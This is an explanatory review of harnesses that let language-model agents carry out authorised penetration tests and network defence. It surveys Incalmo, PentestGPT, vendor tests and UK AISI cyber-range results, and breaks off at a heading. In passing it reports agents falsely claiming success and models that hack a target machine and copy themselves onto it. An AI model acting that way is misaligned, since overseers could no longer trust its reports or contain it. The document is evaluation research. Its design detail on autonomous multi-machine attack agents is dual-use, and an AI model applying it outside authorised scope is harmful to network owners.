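# Red-team and blue-team agent harnesses for automated penetration testing and network defence

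## What penetration testing, network defence and agent harnesses are

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, in which testers look for weaknesses before a real intruder finds them. Network defence means watching systems for intruders and removing the ones who get in. Since 2023 researchers have been handing parts of both jobs to large language models, programs that take in text and return text. A model cannot act on a network by itself, so it needs software around it that supplies tools, memory, instructions, limits and checks. Engineers call this software a harness, or sometimes a scaffold, and a model running in a harness is an agent. A red agent carries out the authorised attack, and a blue agent defends the network.

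### The authorised attack

NIST, the US standards institute, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers set goals, obtain management's documented approval and fix the rules without touching any system. The most important rule is the scope, which defines the systems and actions the owner has authorised. Discovery begins with reconnaissance, in which the testers collect the names and addresses of machines, the services running on them and the versions of those services. They then compare these details with databases of known vulnerabilities.

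At this point the testers have a list of suspected weaknesses, most of which an automatic scanner could have found. A penetration test goes further than a scan because the testers try to exploit each weakness, and a successful attempt proves that it is real. One success often gives only partial control, which the testers use to learn more about the network, gain higher privileges and reach machines that they could not see from outside. Moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. The testers therefore return to discovery after an attack succeeds. According to NIST, most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. The final report describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and explains how to reduce it.

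Testers can start outside the firewall, knowing little more than a range of addresses, or inside it with an ordinary employee's access. Many red agents start inside, in a setup called "assumed breach", where the agent already controls one machine on the internal network. The exercise doesn't cover how an attacker would have got that far.

Penetration tests are risky and expensive. An attack on a live system can break it, and NIST warns that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Because of this risk and the cost, NIST suggests that one test a year may be enough. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review and comparison of automated penetration-testing systems, puts the price of a comprehensive assessment at $2,500 to $50,000 and reports that about 71% of projects have to fit into a single week. This is the commercial case for automation, since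 a one-week test reveals little about a system's security during the rest of the year.

A red-team exercise has a wider target than a penetration test. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which myctrl.tools reproduces, adds that such an exercise examines whether the organisation can defend itself, and that it may include deceiving staff by email, by telephone or in person. The two overlap, since a penetration test can also reveal whether the defenders notice anything. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the client is paying for a list of proven weaknesses or to find out whether the organisation would have stopped the attack. Most published red agents do penetration testing, whatever their names suggest.

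### The defender's work

Network defence largely consists of finding incidents among the events that a large network constantly produces. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence on a system, such as a login. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy.

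Network defenders work from logs, the records of activity on machines and applications. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide on the Australian government's cyber security site, describes the main tools. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers logs in one place, compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools monitor individual machines. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform runs playbooks, which are predefined responses such as quarantining a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a password.

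The people who watch these screens, together with their tools, form the security operations centre (SOC). When an alert arrives, they investigate by gathering evidence, deciding whether an incident has occurred and judging how urgent it is. The next stage is containment, which aims to limit the damage, followed by recovery, which restores whatever the intruder affected. NIST notes that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

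Missed attacks and false alarms both cause harm. If a company collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that manage accounts and permissions), it cannot see what happens on the other two. According to the guide, the more common failure is having so much data and so many false alarms that tired analysts miss the real one. Automated response can also cut off a legitimate user if a playbook wrongly identifies them as an intruder. Because defenders can cause outages themselves, NIST notes that an organisation's leadership may keep the decision to shut down a critical service.

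### The parts of a harness

According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, when checks run and when work stops. The model's weights and the target network are not part of the harness. Writers divide the harness into components in different ways. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) lists eight, most of them drawn from experience with coding agents. The division below loosely follows that list, with examples from security work.

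| Part | Function | Red agent | Blue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Calls the model, executes the action it returns, feeds back the result, repeats | Continues until access is proven or the budget runs out | Continues until the alert is resolved or passed to a person |
| Tool interface | Turns the model's text into actions, and results into text | Scanners, a command line on one machine | Log searches, containment actions |
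| Memory | Stores findings and selects what the model sees next | Machines and accounts found so far | Evidence on the current case |
| Planner | Keeps the list of tasks and picks the next | Which lead to follow | Which explanation to test |
| Sub-agents | Handle narrow tasks, each with its own context | Reconnaissance, exploitation | Triage, investigation |
| Validator | Checks a claimed result against evidence, independently of the agent that made the claim | Does the claimed access exist? | Did containment work, and is the service still up? |
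| Permissions | Sort actions into automatic, needing approval and forbidden | Only systems in scope | Read freely, ask before isolating a server |
| Log | Records prompts, actions and results | Evidence for the report | Audit trail |

Not every harness has all of these. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets the minimum at a loop, a tool interface, management of the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A program that refuses to contact any address off the authorised list meets the last condition, but a prompt telling the model to stay in scope does not, because the model may fail to follow it. Harnesses use a validator for the same reason. An agent that hits an obstacle sometimes falsely reports success, and de Macedo regards asking it not to as the weakest remedy.

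Gertler and colleagues separate permissions from the sandbox, the technical boundary around what the agent's programs can reach. An agent can delete something inside an intact sandbox without having the authority to do so, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has already escaped. A vendor who advertises one "security layer" has not told the buyer which of these failures it prevents.

*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a 630-line Python harness for penetration-testing experiments. Its planner keeps the long-term record and hands one task at a time to an executor. The executor works through the task, returns a summary and is discarded, so that its mistakes and accumulated text do not carry over to the next one. Findings and compromised accounts go into a shared store. The harness runs on a computer outside the target network and sends commands to a single machine inside it,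 which keeps the agent from rewriting its own instructions or log. Happe and Cito point out that none of this is strictly necessary for an attack to succeed. A simpler agent also managed the first steps against their test network, though it did not progress to a multi-stage compromise.

The plain agent, at the simple end of the range, is a general coding agent in its default form, with no parts built for security work. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A plain agent also has a harness, often an elaborate one, but its designers built it for software development.

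### One turn on each side

Suppose a red agent controls one machine and has found a neighbour running an unfamiliar service. The planner selects "identify this service" from its list. The harness sends the model this task as text, along with a short summary from memory of what the agent knows and the standing instructions. The model returns a request to query the service. The permission layer first checks whether the neighbour's address is in scope. It is, so the tool interface sends the query and collects the reply. The memory stores the useful part of the reply, while the log records everything. The loop then calls the model again with the new information. Some turns later, the model may state that it has gained access to the neighbour. The validator then looks for evidence of that access, and the finding enters the report only if the evidence exists.

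On the blue side, a turn typically begins with an alert, such as a login to an employee's account from a machine the employee has never used. The harness passes the alert to the model along with instructions and background on the account. The model then requests a search of the account's recent history, which the permission layer allows without approval because reading logs changes nothing. If the history suggests theft, the model may propose disabling the account, and the permission layer pauses the loop until an analyst responds. If the analyst approves, the tool interface disables the account, and the validator checks that the intruder is locked out and that no service depended on the account.

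Red-team and blue-team harnesses have the same parts, but the red team's results are easier to check. A tester can confirm whether an agent gained access to a machine, while a defender may read every log and still not know whether an odd login came from a thief or an employee with a new laptop.

### From fixed rules to agents

Automated attack tools are older than language models. Emulators such as Caldera, from the US non-profit MITRE, use fixed rules to choose each step from a library of known attacker techniques. They are repeatable, but they fail in situations their developers did not foresee. For defence, researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Training takes a great many attempts, so researchers trained the programs in simulated networks such as the one in CAGE Challenge 4, a public contest for defensive agents.

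Some designers planned most of a harness before a suitable model existed. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) revisits a 2021 plan for an automated team in Locked Shields, a NATO-run defence exercise. The plan had sensors to collect data, a database to store it, an "AI engine" to interpret it, control logic to choose a response, and actuators to carry it out. In a harness, the sensors and actuators would be the tool interface, and the database would be the memory. Dijk and colleagues see language models mainly as a new engine for the middle of this design.

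Research on attacking with language models starts with *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which began by testing three chatbots on 13 practice targets divided into 182 sub-tasks. A human expert carried out the models' instructions and typed back the results. GPT-4, the best of the three, completed 95 sub-tasks but only five whole targets. The most common cause of failure was lost context, as the conversation grew too long for the model to take in and earlier findings dropped out. The models also focused on whatever had come up most recently and neglected other leads.

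PentestGPT was designed to address those two faults. One module kept a tree of completed and pending tasks and chose the next one. After every update, the program checked that only the lowest branches had changed, in case the model had invented a new history for the test. A second module turned the chosen task into concrete operations, and a third condensed tool output. With this structure, the system completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone.

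The system still only gave advice. A person carried out every step, and how much that person contributed is open to dispute. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) points to a published demonstration in which the human operator realised, without the system's help, that a firewall was making a tool fail. The results of the field's first well-known harness therefore also depended, to an unknown degree, on the expert using it.

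Later systems worked without the expert. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces their development through 81 papers. Designers first let models use tools directly, but long tests produced more text than the models could handle. From 2024, designers divided the work among several agents, partly to keep each one's context short. In the newest systems, they also train the model, rewarding it when it captures a hidden string or gains control of a machine. The survey includes two papers from 2023 and 37 from 2025. Only two of the 81 are about defence, though the selection rules favoured attack and excluded work on intrusion detection alone. According to Happe and Cito, the current version of PentestGPT runs on top of Claude Code, so the name now refers to two very different harnesses.

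### Exercises, ranges and live networks

Researchers test these agents in three settings. The first is the capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, in which a player proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a vulnerable system. A computer can check the flag, so CTFs are easy to run in bulk. He et al. note that CTFs typically present a single target, already identified, with no active defence.

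A cyber range is a purpose-built network of real or simulated machines. Game of Active Directory, the range that Happe and Cito use, has five Windows servers in three administrative domains, with common weaknesses planted throughout. The range for the Locked Shields exercise is far larger, and each team defends more than 140 physical and virtual hosts against human attackers for two days. Organisers score the teams on keeping services available and reporting incidents as well as on stopping attacks.

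A live test takes place on a network that an organisation depends on. The network has users, forgotten machines, and defenders who may or may not be paying attention, and the scope of the test is legally binding. The literature does not always use "live" in this sense. Happe and Cito call their range a live testbed, meaning that it runs real operating systems, but an agent that breaks one does not disrupt a business.

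### What a score belongs to

Gertler and colleagues argue that a result should be attributed to a model and harness together, under a stated environment, budget and protocol. They cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% (one task) in one coding harness and 12% (six tasks) in another. The gap is only five tasks, and the comparison did not equalise computing, so part of the gap may come from one harness using more.

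A system's score depends on its token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write during an attempt, and on the number of attempts allowed. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and pass@k is the share solved in at least one of k attempts, so the same system can score much higher at pass@5 than at pass@1. The architecture residual estimates what a specialised harness adds. It is the system's score minus the score of a plain agent using the closest matching model. This estimate is imperfect. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) observes that developers now train leading models using specific harnesses, so a plain agent from the model's own maker may start with an advantage.

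Views differ on how much an agent's success or failure in taking over a test network depends on the model, the harness, the budget and the choice of target. One view is that the harness decides the result, because models that struggle with a bare command line succeed when they get better actions and a better record of the network. This is the reasoning behind Incalmo, a harness for attacks across many machines. A rival view credits the model and its budget, and is supported by Peng and colleagues' finding that plain coding agents outscored most of the specialised harnesses they tested. A third view is that the harness is there mainly to check the model's claims and actions. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and found this need largely unmet, as the field has not yet set firm limits on agents' authority.

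## The view that the harness decides the result

The main evidence for this view is Incalmo, a system built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. Incalmo reached a key target in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best earlier design did so in only three. Both ran the same model, so the difference has to come from what surrounds it.

### How earlier harnesses failed

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, first ran five existing systems on ten simulated networks. CyberSecEval 3 and CAI were published harnesses that worked without a person. ExpertPromptShell was little more than a command line and a prompt that the team wrote with an expert at a model company. The other two were PentestGPT, whose suggestions a person typed in, and the rule-based emulator Caldera. Almost every run failed. ExpertPromptShell did best, taking some data from two of the ten networks.

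To find out why, the team worked out a reference solution for each network and compared the systems' logs with it. ExpertPromptShell completed 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model and the network.

Much of the effort went into irrelevant work. On the two networks that the team examined most closely, 47–90% of ExpertPromptShell's tasks were not part of the reference solution. That range probably overstates the waste, since an attacker who doesn't know the solution has to try some approaches that fail. PentestGPT spent time covering its tracks on the attacker's own computer, and Caldera often attacked that computer.

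Even when the agents chose a relevant task, they often used the wrong commands. This happened in between 6% and 41% of ExpertPromptShell's relevant tasks. One such mistake can end an attack, because an agent that fails to get into one machine never reaches the machines behind it.

Agents that did get in had trouble keeping their access. ExpertPromptShell often repeated the original break-in to run something on a compromised machine, instead of setting up a lasting connection as a human team would. Repeating the break-in can fail on one machine, and the chance of failure grows with each machine added to the chain.

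Command output filled up the model's context. In one run, ExpertPromptShell issued 108 commands and ended with 54,000 tokens of context. A single command added more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think this clutter makes it hard for a model to keep to a plan, and the first PentestGPT experiments suggested the same in 2023.

### Planning in tasks instead of commands

Human red teams plan in stages, such as getting into a server or finding what is stored on it, and they use established tools for the details. Singer and colleagues built Incalmo to let a model work the same way. The model can choose from five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. It writes its plan as a short Python function, which can, for example, retrieve every known network and scan each in turn.

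Programs called task agents then carry out the tasks. In the standard version, these are ordinary code with no language model. When the model outputs a request to move to a particular machine, the task agent looks up that machine's known weaknesses, finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it, so the model doesn't write the underlying commands.

Three services support the planner and the task agents:

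- The environment state service is a database of the machines, software and credentials found so far. The model queries it when it needs a fact, so most of what the agent has learned stays out of the context.
- The attack graph service uses the same database to work out which routes might lead from the machines already under control to a given target. It does this by brute-force search, which the team found fast enough for networks of a few hundred machines.
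- The command-and-control service maintains the connections to compromised machines.

The design closely follows the list of failures. The task agents deal with faulty commands, the command-and-control service with fragile access, and the state service with overloaded context. The short menu of tasks and the attack graph should also keep the model from doing irrelevant work.

One of the test networks is modelled on the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The real attackers entered through web servers with a known flaw, found stored passwords and took data from 48 databases. Incalmo, with Claude Sonnet 4 as its planner, took over one web server and found that it gave no way further into the network. The model then chose the other web server, searched it, found credentials and used them to reach the databases. The model made only a handful of decisions, because the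 task agents carried out the steps in between.

### Results on 40 networks

The team built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 simulated networks for multi-host attacks. Each network has 22 to 50 machines. The researchers designed ten by hand, using public reports of real breaches and layouts from earlier studies. A program generated the other 30 by choosing two to four sub-networks at random, connecting them, and planting weaknesses along routes to the targets. A checker then confirmed that each target was reachable. The weaknesses include passwords stored in plain text and published software flaws.

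Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell each had five attempts per network, with a limit of 75 minutes per attempt. Both used Sonnet 4.

| Result | Incalmo (networks of 40) | ExpertPromptShell (networks of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one key asset, in at least one attempt | 37 | 3 |
| At least one key asset, in all five attempts | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the key assets, over five attempts | 21 | 0 |
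| All key assets, over five attempts | 9 | 0 |

The headline figure of 37 is lenient, because it counts one asset in one of five attempts as a success. The second row matters more to anyone who wants to use such a tool, and Incalmo's lead is just as clear there. Its successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

Incalmo was much less successful at finding every asset. In some runs the model took one asset and stopped. In many, it never queried the attack graph service for remaining routes, although that information was available. The three networks where Incalmo failed completely required scans from inside the network as well as from outside, and the models did not seem to account for the new machines that a scan from a new position could reveal.

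The test also covered only models from 2025 or earlier, and the team could not include GPT-5 because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks. It used only known vulnerabilities, and nobody was defending the networks.

### Where Incalmo's gain comes from

Singer and colleagues returned to the ten original networks to run ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They first varied the planning model. Ten models, from small, cheap ones to Sonnet 4, each succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the small models, took the data from every database in the Equifax network, where Sonnet 4 in ExpertPromptShell had taken only one file. The team concluded that the level at which a model plans matters more than its size.

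Next they took away the five tasks. The models could still query the state and attack graph services, and they had 19 ready-made lower-level actions, such as reading a file or running one particular exploit. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. Removing access to the two services but keeping the five tasks had a smaller effect, and each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

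In a final experiment, the team replaced the coded task agents with language models on three networks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three when it did the planning and carried out all five kinds of task. It succeeded on all three when it replaced only the agent for moving between machines. Each model-driven agent had only ten interactions per task, so allowing more might have changed the result.

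The models therefore failed when they had working exploits but had to assemble them into an attack, and when they had the right menu of tasks but had to work out how to perform them. They succeeded once Incalmo supplied, as code, most of the procedure for turning "move to that machine" into the right sequence of look-ups and actions. A good deal of a penetration tester's knowledge lies in that procedure.

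The 37-to-3 result could mean that a better interface let the models use an ability they already had. The ablations fit another explanation at least as well, that the harness did the hardest parts of the job for the model. Both explanations credit the harness, but under the second, the gain should shrink wherever its code doesn't fit the target. In its June 2025 account of an earlier ten-network version of the study, Anthropic said that some of Incalmo's tooling "was built specifically with these research scenarios in mind" and that real networks would need new tools. The 30 generated networks in MHBench test unfamiliar layouts but not unfamiliar weaknesses. Incalmo later failed on a university network.

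The model's contribution is harder to establish. The obvious control is a fixed script that replaces the model, uses the same five tasks and tries every route the attack graph service lists. Singer and colleagues did not run one, and Caldera is not a substitute because it used its own library and had none of Incalmo's services. Such a script might have done fairly well, since weak and strong planners scored so similarly and a script would not have stopped after the first asset. But a model can change its plan after an unexpected error, which a script can do only if its author foresaw the error.

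### Failures that better tools fix, and failures that persist

If harnesses work by making up for models' weaknesses, their value depends on which of those weaknesses last. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, tried to separate lasting weaknesses from temporary ones. They ran five existing harnesses on three benchmarks, and two researchers then classified 200 failed runs by cause.

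In 42% of the failures, classed as Type A, the agent has the right idea but lacks a tool, gets a command wrong or misreads the output. Better engineering fixes these problems. Giving the original PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked raised its score on XBOW, a set of 104 web-security challenges, from 27% to 38%.

The other 58% were Type B, in which the agent has adequate tools but manages the attack poorly. It may forget credentials it found earlier, commit too soon to one line of attack, or keep collecting information without using it. These failures dominate long attacks. On XBOW, where a task usually takes one to three steps, better tooling resolved 68% of failures. On Game of Active Directory, the five-server Windows range where attacks take five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted despite better tooling.

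Deng and colleagues trace Type B failures to one missing ability: the agents cannot judge, while working, how hard a path is. An experienced tester who has failed five times on one path knows to try another. PentestGPT V2, the harness they built in response, approximates that judgement with a difficulty score for each path:

$$\text{difficulty} = 0.3\,\hat{H} + 0.3\,(1-E) + 0.2\,C + 0.2\,(1-S)$$

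Here $\hat{H}$ is the model's estimate of the number of steps left, scaled against the other open paths. $E$ measures the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1.0 for verified access. $C$ is the share of the context window already used, and $S$ is the success rate on this path so far. $\hat{H}$ is scaled because the model's raw estimates were wrong by about four steps on average, although it ranked paths reasonably well.

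The agent goes back to gathering information if the score is above 0.6 and attempts the attack if it is below 0.3. In between, the model decides. If a path still scores above 0.8 after more than three attempts, the harness drops it, but newly found credentials can reopen it. Besides this planner, V2 has structured interfaces to 38 security tools and a memory that stores findings outside the context.

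Across 13 practice machines, the original PentestGPT followed a path for an average of 12.4 steps before changing course, compared with 5.1 for V2. On one hard machine, the original made 47 failed attempts to crack a password and never recovered, while V2 gave up on the password and found another way in.

The team also added V2's components one at a time, using GPT-5.2. The tool interfaces raised the XBOW score from 54% to 68% but made no difference on Game of Active Directory, where the agent still took over two of five machines. The planner and the memory then added one machine each. These results fit the sorting of failures well, although a gain of one machine is little evidence. The complete system outscored four earlier harnesses running the same models.

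V2 tends to abandon correct paths that are unfamiliar, because its difficulty score cannot distinguish them from hopeless ones. On one practice machine that used an undocumented communication protocol, the harness abandoned the correct path after three failed attempts.

Some evidence in the same study counts against the harness view. On XBOW, the five older harnesses scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues say that the gap between harnesses shrank by more than half on these tests. That is about right for XBOW relative to the lowest score, but in percentage points the gap only fell from 12 to 9. The weakest harness with GPT-5 still beat the strongest with GPT-4o. The team argues that the older designs mostly compensated for short context windows and poor knowledge of tools, which newer models have largely outgrown. They expect planning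 and memory to remain valuable, but this forecast is based on models that later ones have already overtaken.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the argument in a general form that covers agents of every kind. Let $B(M,H)$ be the score of model $M$ in harness $H$. They define two variances:

$$HV(M)=\mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)] \qquad MV(H)=\mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)]$$

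$HV$ measures how much a model's score changes when the harness changes, and $MV$ measures how much a harness's score changes when the model changes. According to the Binding Constraint Thesis, $HV$ is often as large as $MV$ or larger, provided that the tasks are long and the models are of comparable strength. The reasoning is that a model receives only the context that the harness assembles, and it can correct an error only if the harness reports it.

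Their controlled evidence comes from coding, where they tested three models in three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance from the harness was 7.8 times the variance from the model.

That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses were tested. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that sat close together on a coding leaderboard, which keeps the variance between models small. They also designed the harnesses to differ, from one with no error recovery to one that checked its own work and could roll back to an earlier state. They say that the ratio is not universal, and that a similar experiment could refute the thesis by finding more variance between models than between harnesses.

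People who apply the thesis to security can easily forget that it covers only comparable models. The thesis supports a claim such as "among this year's leading models, the choice of harness may matter more than the choice of model", but not the claim that a good harness outweighs a new generation of models, which is a comparison it excludes. Incalmo's results go further than the thesis, since its ten planners were plainly unequal and still performed similarly.

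### The Cato Networks test

Security companies have embraced the harness view. In *The Agentic Attacker*, Mittelman, Soprin and colleagues (2026) describe a test at Cato Networks, a network-security vendor. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to an agent platform, security tools and written guidance, and had it attack a Windows network in their own laboratory. According to CyberScoop's *Forget the model*, the agent started with an attack machine, the target's public address and an ordinary employee's credentials, but no map of the network. In the fastest successful run, it gained full administrative control in 40 minutes from a single prompt.

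The team tried six scenarios and found that early runs failed and later ones succeeded, mainly because of better guidance, context and tools. They concluded that "the stack mattered more than the model". One of the authors, Guy Waizel, told CyberScoop that other models would probably do about as well.

Mittelman and colleagues report no run in which GPT-5.5 attacked the same network from an ordinary coding harness, so we can't tell how far the model would have got without Cato's additions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain, Researchers Claim* reports that the 40-minute run drew on lessons from the earlier experiments, and that Cato has not released the prompts. Some of the "better guidance" behind the improvement between runs may therefore have been knowledge of this particular laboratory. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 in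 a well-prepared harness can take over a test network, but weak evidence about whether the model or the harness was responsible.

Other vendors quoted by CyberScoop make similar claims about their own products. Tenable, for example, runs each new model through its harness, Hexa, and compares the results. Published scores from those comparisons would show how much the model matters when the harness stays the same, which is half of the evidence the Cato test lacks.

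### Incalmo's networks without Incalmo

Newer models have since attacked some of the same networks without Incalmo's help. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic tested several of its models on nine of the networks, giving them only a command line on a standard attack machine. At least one model reached a key asset on four of them, and no model did on the other five. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 took all the personal data from the Equifax network in only two of five attempts. Sonnet 3.5 in the same position had given up without scanning the target network.

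Anthropic concluded that specialised harnesses "become less necessary as the base model improves". The Equifax case supports this, but it also shows how much Incalmo helped at the time. With Incalmo, the small Haiku 3.5 had already extracted the data from every database in that network. A much stronger model later did the same without Incalmo, but less than half the time.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) suggests that the model matters more than this view implies. In its experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked eight MHBench networks through CAI, one of the general security harnesses that had made no progress with Sonnet 4 in the Incalmo study. With an hour per network and no defenders, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags, while a smaller model, alias2-mini, captured none in the same harness. The comparison with the Incalmo study is rough because CAI had since changed and some of the networks were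 smaller. Neither study tested Incalmo with Opus 4.6, so the size of Incalmo's remaining advantage is unknown.

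## The view that the model and its budget decide the result

A simpler explanation for CAI's success with Opus 4.6 is that the model got better and the harness hardly mattered. On this view, a basic loop with standard tools is enough. A specialised harness mostly adds text or code, such as a plan, a record of findings or a script that gets a command right, and a capable model can write these itself. If it gets stuck, it can use more tokens to try another approach. Anyone who wants a better red agent should therefore wait for the next model or pay for longer runs, because an elaborate harness will soon be out of date.

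Some attacks seem to need little more than the model and its budget. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models broke into a target machine and copied themselves onto it while running in general-purpose harnesses not tuned for the task. However, the researchers named the target, and one version used a separate sub-agent for the copying so that the context would not overflow. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, a plain agent, can now write and run scripts that a novice user could not.

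### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The most detailed evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and other AISI publications describe two cyber ranges that the institute built. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. In each range, the agent starts with access to the network, and experts have arranged vulnerabilities into a path to the final goal.

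AISI divides each path into steps, 32 for The Last Ones and seven for Cooling Tower. An agent's score is the number of steps it completes, averaged over several runs. The steps form a chain, so an agent that cannot get past step 11 scores about 11, even if it could have handled step 20 well.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On The Last Ones, with 10 million tokens per run, the oldest model, GPT-4o, averaged 1.7 steps and the newest, Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before at the same budget. Progress on Cooling Tower was much slower. The most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past three.

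The steps vary widely in difficulty. The best run on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that these would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). By that estimate, the last ten steps take more work than the first 22. AISI's later publications put the whole attack at about 20 hours. A model that averages 16 steps has therefore done well under half the work.

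### What a larger token budget buys

In the same study, AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens and saw gains of up to 59%, "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". This is the budget half of the argument, that an attacker who knows nothing about harnesses can still get better results by paying for a longer run.

The scores rose log-linearly, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 makes a convenient example. It averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, and adding the full 59% gives 15.6 steps at 100 million, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for that budget. For a budget of $T$ tokens, the line through those two points is:

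$$\text{steps} \approx 9.8 + 5.8\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{T}{10\text{ million}}\right)$$

Doubling the token budget $T$ adds about 1.7 steps. The agent would average 11.5 steps at 20 million tokens, 13.3 at 40 million and 15.0 at 80 million. Going from 10 to 20 million uses an extra 10 million tokens, while going from 40 to 80 million uses an extra 40 million for about the same gain.

A larger budget helps, but it appears to be a poor substitute for a better model. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 67 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. A run of 100 million tokens with this model cost AISI about $85, so a single attempt would cost about $57,000. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds that far, and the steps get harder, so the real figure could be higher. But two months after Opus 4.6 came out, a newer model finished the range within 100 million tokens.

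Shorter tasks show the same pattern. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. The average run cost around $10, so a tester who stops at a few million tokens may miss successes that are cheap to find.

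Longer runs do not always help, though. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro could use 100 million tokens for an estimated $1.19, but it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. Irregular suggests judging a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. That cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong.

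### Complete attacks in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It could not complete Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few runs, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

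By July, complete attacks were no longer rare. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot was about to release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also includes results for the strongest American models. The table shows scores on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens per run.

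| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | — | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The two columns need to be read together because the averages for Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 are only a step apart, but Kimi K3 finished once and Opus 4.6 never did.

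AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of short, self-contained tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. Every model gets a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens per task, so changes over time should come mainly from the models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

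The direction of this trend is more certain than its speed. Leaving out any single model still gives a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI timed real experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The set also has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them, so it can't measure those models' limits.

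### Zero Energy

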